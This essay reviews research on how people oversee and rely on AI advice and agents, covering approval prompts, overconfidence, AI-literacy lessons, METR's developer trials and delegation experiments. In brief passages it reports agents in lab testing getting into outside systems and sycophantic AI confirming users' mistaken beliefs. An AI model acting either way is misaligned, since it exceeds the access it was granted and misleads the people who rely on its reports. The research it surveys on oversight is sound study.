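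Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they do object when they pay attention. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Reviewing plans is also a better use of their time than reading prompts, because a bad plan can waste the whole job, and reading a hundred prompts at ten seconds each would take about 17 minutes.

In Anthropic's test of human review, paid testers let most of the harmful actions through and did worse as sessions went on. Anthropic published the result to promote a setting that asks users for fewer approvals, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

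If people catch very few mistakes when they review approval prompts, turning the prompts off may save them time with little loss of safety. They would still have reason to limit the damage a mistake can do, for example by keeping a backup or restricting what the agent can access. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't seem to take such precautions any more than others did. This is better evidence of over-delegation than the approval rate, although some of them may have been doing work where a mistake would do little harm.

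Most Claude Code users presumably know more about software than the average person, so that knowledge doesn't seem to stop people from approving prompts by habit. It may still reduce the habit, but Anthropic didn't publish approval rates by level of technical knowledge.

Professional knowledge of AI doesn't guarantee that people will set good limits on agents either. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all confirmed that agents they were testing had got into outside systems.

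### People who overrate their work with AI

To delegate the right amount of authority, people need to know how good their results with AI are. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested this knowledge in 246 US adults. Each person attempted 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. On average, they got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5.

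ChatGPT averaged 13.65 on its own, so people would have done slightly better by accepting its answers. About 59% said they relied on it heavily, often pasting in the question and taking the answer without looking further.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher didn't score any better, but they overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of .21. Judging by the published averages and spreads, a person one standard deviation higher in self-rated understanding would overestimate their score by about 0.8 problems more.

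A second study, with 452 people, offered a small bonus for accurate estimates. People with ChatGPT still overestimated their scores, by 3.8 problems, and the correlation with self-rated understanding was almost the same, at .20. But people who worked without AI overestimated theirs by 3.9. Using ChatGPT raised people's scores by about 3.6 problems, and in this study it didn't make them more overconfident.

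Fernandes and colleagues measured knowledge of AI with a 31-item self-rating questionnaire, which they list as a limitation. Their results therefore don't establish that people who understand AI are worse at judging their own work. People who overrate their understanding of AI may also overrate their performance on logic problems. That alone could produce a correlation of .2, even if real knowledge had no effect or made people more accurate. A test of how language models work would help to separate these explanations.

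The studies also give some idea of how well people can choose what to check. After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their answer. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person are compared, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, versus 50% by chance. An employee who checks only the agent decisions that seem doubtful would therefore miss many of the bad ones. In the second study, people who rated their own understanding higher were slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the first, that relation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

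These were logic problems, and no one had to give ChatGPT any authority. People who can run code or open the restored files may judge their results better than people who can rely only on their own reasoning.

### Is a little knowledge worse than none?

Some psychologists think beginners are especially prone to overconfidence, because they have learned enough to feel competent but not enough to see what they are missing. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) applied this idea to AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about the right amount.

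They tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had a few seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

The researchers scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions testing knowledge of AI counted for a fifth of the score, and only 25 people got both right. How much the person had heard or read about AI counted for two-fifths. Experience with programming or using products they recognised as AI counted for the other two-fifths.

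The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest background score, 25% for those with mid-range scores, and 16% for those with the highest. This looks like the expected curve, but the evidence for the fall is weaker than for the rise, because the published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42 and three-quarters of people scored below roughly 0.31. So for most participants, more background went with more reliance on the AI.

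The 16% seems to be the prediction for a perfect score of 1, but the highest actual score was 0.86, for which the same coefficients give about 19%. People with a lot of AI background may well rely on AI less than people with some, but very few of those surveyed had a lot.

Someone who changes an answer to follow correct advice has used the AI well. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that corrected an error rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This supports the idea that knowledgeable people rely on AI more selectively, at least when they have reason to doubt themselves.

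### Cadets who followed less bad advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets scored higher on AI background (0.41 against 0.25) and almost twice as high on the quiz.

The cadets were also less easily misled by bad AI advice. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, their predicted chance of switching to a wrong answer was about 8%, compared with about 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

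Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the gap. In the same statistical model, AI background wasn't clearly related to following bad advice, but attending West Point was. Cadets study military decision-making and may expect to identify real targets one day, so they had more reason to take the task seriously. They also took part in May 2025, three years after the public. By then, many people had seen ChatGPT give wrong answers in a confident tone.

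The researchers also report that cadets and the public rejected good advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. If that is right, the cadets had learned to resist bad advice without becoming more willing to take good advice, and would still delegate too little to a reliable system.

But the figures for how often people rejected good advice are probably too high. The public's 45% is a share of 1,592 trials, close to the number we would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4⁄9 ≈ 1,560). So it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and didn't need changing. We can't work out from the published counts how often people turned down a useful correction.

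The cadets did pay more attention to the adviser's stated reliability. They changed their answers almost twice as often when it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Giving a well-tested system more weight would be sensible in real life, although it didn't help in this experiment because the advice was right or wrong at random under either description. An employee could likewise ask for evidence that an agent files contracts correctly before deciding how closely to watch it.

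### Developers who misjudged their speed

Even subject experts can misjudge what AI does for them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task.

METR (2026) found that tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' estimates of AI's effect were too favorable by about 40 percentage points, so they must have thought it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

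In the rule's terms, the developers were wrong about *B*, the benefit. If using AI makes a job slower and the result is no better, delegation isn't worthwhile, however reliable the AI is. The trial measured time, so it doesn't show whether they trusted bad code or gave an agent too much access.

The slowdown finding is out of date. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that developers in the first trial mainly used Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude models from that period. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

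The true time saving was probably larger, because developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to measure.

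The developers' belief that AI made them faster was therefore wrong in early 2025 and probably right a year later. Even if their opinion never changed, they could have gone from badly to fairly well calibrated because the tools improved. This is a reason to be careful with any study that labels a group of users overconfident, since the label depends on which model they were using.

Developers who are too optimistic about AI on average can still choose sensibly between tasks, and they do seem to have some idea of which tasks suit it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated that AI made tasks 6% faster overall, but 12% faster when the developer had predicted a substantial time saving.

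### More speed than value

A later survey suggests that many technical workers still overrate AI's benefits. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. They had been programming for 12 years on average and using coding agents for seven months. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

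Speed and value differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher might have an agent build a dashboard in ten minutes that would have taken two days, but if nobody needed the dashboard, the benefit isn't two days' pay. In the worked example, suppose the user thinks a job is worth $60 when it is really worth $20. Delegating without a check then loses $31 per job, and delegating with a check that catches half of the mistakes loses $16.

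Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people said on two or more questions that AI multiplied the value of their work at least tenfold. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. They may have learned to use AI better, or they may use it more because they believe in it. The survey measured experience, not knowledge of how models work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample could easily lean towards enthusiasts.

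METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that their answers were more accurate because they knew about its earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. If METR is right, they were better calibrated because they knew about a specific error that people like them had made, not because of their general technical understanding.

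### Why expertise isn't enough

Research on other kinds of expert helps explain these mistakes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, report that American forecasters do very well by this standard. Studies have also found good calibration among bridge players and interest-rate experts, but poor calibration among clinical psychologists.

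Wright and colleagues think feedback accounts for much of the difference. Forecasters find out within a day or so whether they were right, and their forecasts don't affect the weather. Many other experts find out late, never, or only about the option they chose.

The developers in METR's first trial could see that a piece of code passed its tests, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI, and more programming experience wouldn't have told them. Someone who approves permission prompts learns even less, because a harmful action may look the same as a safe one until weeks later.

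People also have to notice feedback to learn from it. Wright and colleagues describe a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week but were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up. The study's researchers thought the dealers had no reason to keep track. Similarly, someone can run hundreds of agent sessions without learning how often the agent is wrong.

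An employee could get better feedback by thoroughly checking a random sample of an agent's finished jobs instead of glancing at all of them. In the worked example, unchecked delegation is worthwhile if the agent succeeds more than 94.3% of the time. If 52 randomly chosen jobs are all right, the employee can be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is above that threshold. The employee can do this without understanding language models, but must be able to recognise a wrongly deleted contract. A sample that small could easily miss a mistake that happens once in a thousand jobs, which would matter if that mistake cost $100,000 instead of $1,000.

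## Whether teaching people about AI changes how they rely on it

An employee who checks a random sample of an agent's work learns how reliable that agent is. A course on language models teaches something more general, which may or may not help the employee delegate well. Surveys can't settle whether it does, because people who know about AI also differ from others in their jobs, interests and temperament, and may have learned about it by using it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study of clinicians as evidence that knowledge reduces over-reliance. Clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely as those who were "extremely familiar" to choose a treatment that matched an AI system's recommendation. But the clinicians who were extremely familiar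 with machine learning may also have been more confident as doctors.

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. Participants received AI advice on programming tasks, and those with higher AI literacy took less of it, especially when it was bad but also when it was good. They may have understood AI's mistakes better, or they may have been better programmers who needed less advice of any kind.

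Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets a lesson. The two groups should then be alike on average in every other way, so any difference in how they treat AI comes from the lesson or from chance.

Researchers also have to count both the wrong answers people accept and the right ones they reject. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), many studies count only how often people switch to the AI's answer. By that measure, a lesson that made people reject every AI answer would appear to eliminate over-reliance.

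### A four-minute lesson

Early experiments were encouraging. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short warning that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data made people less likely to over-rely on it. Chiang and Yin published another experiment in 2022 on machine-learning lessons for lay people. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

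Puppart and Aru tried a similar lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read about how ChatGPT predicts text, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The lesson took about four minutes on average and the control text about one. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

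Students who had the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The lesson group also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

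The table applies these rates to 100 answers from AI systems that differ in how often they are wrong. This assumes students would accept and refuse answers at the same rates for each system. Totals are rounded separately.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Group | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, as in the trial | No lesson | 28 | 10 | 38 |
| | Lesson | 24 | 18 | 43 |
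| 70 | No lesson | 39 | 6 | 45 |
| | Lesson | 34 | 11 | 45 |
| 10 | No lesson | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| | Lesson | 5 | 33 | 38 |

If an AI system gives 70 wrong answers in 100, the lesson reduces over-reliance but leaves the total unchanged. The total would fall only if the system were wrong more than about 71% of the time, and there would be little reason to consult such a system.

The two errors don't always cost the same, though. In the earlier example, the agent gets a $60 job right 95% of the time, and a mistake costs $1,000. If the lesson changed an employee's behaviour as much as it changed the students', accepting fewer mistakes would save $3.60 per job, but refusing more good work would cost about $10 per job. The lesson would save money overall only if a mistake cost more than about $2,800.

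The trial's design probably made refusing look worse than it usually is. When a student refused ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the multiple-choice options, so a student who refused a right answer to work it out alone could never get the puzzle right. Refusing wrong answers didn't help much either. Students did so 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times (32%), while guessing among the four options would have given 25%. An employee who stops an AI agent from wrongly deleting a file doesn't have this problem, because leaving the file where it is does no harm.

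Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply made students warier of ChatGPT, because students should then also have accepted fewer wrong answers. But the trial was too small to rule out that they did.

### Less trust without better judgement

Other experiments suggest that general warnings lower people's trust without helping them tell good advice from bad. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from a German research centre, describes two experiments in which people classified images with advice that got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

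In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about the risks of using language models for health information trusted the models less, but were no more confident overall about when to rely on them. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy did become more confident in their decisions, while lower scorers lost more trust and gained no confidence.

When trust in AI falls after a lesson, the lesson may not be the cause. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played the training of a language model and 133 served as a control group. The role-players rated their AI literacy higher afterwards, but trust fell in both groups. Without the control group, the researchers could have attributed the whole fall to the role-play.

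Raising trust has the opposite drawback. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who answered questions with and without a language model. When the physicians thought that a source cited by the model supported its answer, they more often corrected their own mistakes by taking correct advice (77% against 34%). But when they had been right themselves, they resisted wrong advice much less often (35% against 92%). The trade-off is the same as in the Estonian trial, although this comparison wasn't randomised, so the questions may have differed in other ways.

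Some people need to trust AI more. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of ChatGPT use on quiz problems, students ignored correct suggestions and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, but followed incorrect suggestions in only about 4%. A lesson about AI's failures could make students like these do worse.

### Practising the checks

A longer lesson with practice may avoid some of this trade-off. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* tested a two-hour workshop with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

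Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% for the control group. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), but that difference could be due to chance. After accepting a weak prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. Their final scores averaged 11.4 out of 20, about one point higher than the control group's.

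The workshop also seems to have reduced the harm from rejecting good prompts. Control pupils' answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Trained pupils' answers showed no such drop, probably because they could write good prompts themselves.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the timetable determined which classes attended, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. The pupils were also accepting prompts rather than answers, though those who attended judged the chatbot's answers more accurately.

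Lessons can also improve the advice people get from AI. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) compared general training with training about sycophancy, the tendency of AI to agree with users even when they are wrong. In an experiment with 60 people, the training made the AI less likely to repeat users' incorrect rankings. But users' mistakes still carried over into the AI's advice and lowered their final performance. Similarly, an employee who wrongly tells an agent that a folder holds only duplicates may get a report that seems to confirm it.

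### A lesson that increased delegation

Only one of these experiments let people hand over a final decision, and teaching them about AI and human abilities made them delegate more. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (Pinski, 2024) describes this trial of 111 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Half read and summarised a lesson on the strengths and weaknesses of people and AI at recognising images, including people's overconfidence. The others had no lesson. Everyone then had eight difficult pictures to classify and could hand any of them to an AI system, whose answer would count as their own.

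People delegated 62.3% of the pictures if they had the lesson and 48.2% if they hadn't. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 26 points for the difference. The lesson also made people slightly less keen to keep using AI, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, which fits the idea that AI loses some of its appeal when it seems less magical.

More delegation was associated with better results, but that doesn't show that people made better choices about which pictures to delegate. On their own, people classified only 28% of the pictures correctly. Those who delegated everything scored about 21 points higher than those who delegated nothing, which suggests that the AI got about half of the pictures right. Delegating more pictures at random would therefore have raised scores too. Leffrang and colleagues make a similar objection in the plan for their study, *Beneficial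 Mistrust in Generative AI*, where they argue that experiments in which AI mostly helps are a biased test of how people treat it. Pinski doesn't report separately how often people delegated the pictures that the AI got right and those it got wrong.

Pinski also concludes that the lesson brought people's choices closer to their own judgements of whether a person or an AI suited the task. The published estimates hardly support this. Each extra point in people's ratings of how well a task suited a person was associated with 10 percentage points less delegation in the lesson group and 8 points less in the control group. That difference is only about a fifth of its standard error. The two groups' estimates for how well a task suited AI were almost as close.

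The Estonian lesson was mostly about ChatGPT's limitations, and students rejected more of its answers. Pinski's lesson covered the weaknesses of both people and AI, and participants delegated more. The content of a lesson may matter more than whether people have one, though the two trials also differed in their tasks and participants.

### Feedback on an AI system's record

Another way to teach people is to show them how often a particular AI system has been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with psychology students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their third experiment, each student got advice on four reasoning questions from an AI assistant that was randomly assigned to be right every time or wrong every time. The researchers told only some of the students the correct answers afterwards. On a fifth question, the assistant always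 argued against a correct answer that the student had given and was very sure about.

The table shows how many students gave up their right answer after a conversation with the assistant.

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Feedback made students much less likely to follow the unreliable assistant. It also made them more likely to follow the reliable one, which is usually sensible but was a mistake on this question. Unlike a general warning, feedback raised or lowered trust depending on how good the assistant had been, but it didn't help students notice when a good assistant was wrong.

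All the students had read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Nearly half of those who got no feedback still gave up a right answer on the unreliable assistant's advice. The experiment can't show how much the warning helped, because everyone received it.

Some students seem to have noticed the mistakes without acting on them. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students said the assistant that had always been wrong made more errors than the one that had always been right. Yet the two were about equally persuasive on the last question, at 89% and 90%.

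Without feedback on an AI system's performance, people may judge it by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that how much people relied on a model depended on how often it agreed with answers they were confident about. An employee who is sure that a contract has expired may therefore lose trust in an agent that correctly says it hasn't.

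A short record can also mislead. An agent that is right 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of getting four independent jobs in a row right (0.7⁴). A record also helps only if the later jobs resemble the earlier ones. An agent that has sorted invoices well for a month may still do badly with contracts.

No trial seems to have compared giving people a general lesson about AI with showing them a record of an agent's work on their own tasks. The experiment with startup founders didn't make this comparison, because the founders learned about AI in general and delegated nothing.

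### No trial has measured authority over agents

No randomised trial seems to have tested whether teaching people about AI changes how much authority they give an agent. Pinski's participants let an AI system decide what was in a picture, but the system couldn't delete, send or buy anything. The other experiments measured people's trust in AI or whether they took its advice.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how much authority people would give an agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and reported how much autonomy it should have, and how much of their approval it should need, for each one. They wanted the most approval for an email task with moderate stakes, more than for a high-stakes task whose result they could check. A trial that asked only about trust in "the agent" would miss that difference.

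A better trial could give each participant a copy of their own shared drive and an agent that makes a known number of mistakes. The researchers would randomly assign people to get a lesson on how agents work, a sample of the agent's work on their own files that had been checked for mistakes, both, or neither. They would then record which actions people let the agent take without asking, which mistakes got through, and how much of its correct work people blocked. Repeating the measurements a month later would show whether the effects last. The French researchers waited only two days after their workshop, and the Estonian students started their puzzles right after the lesson.
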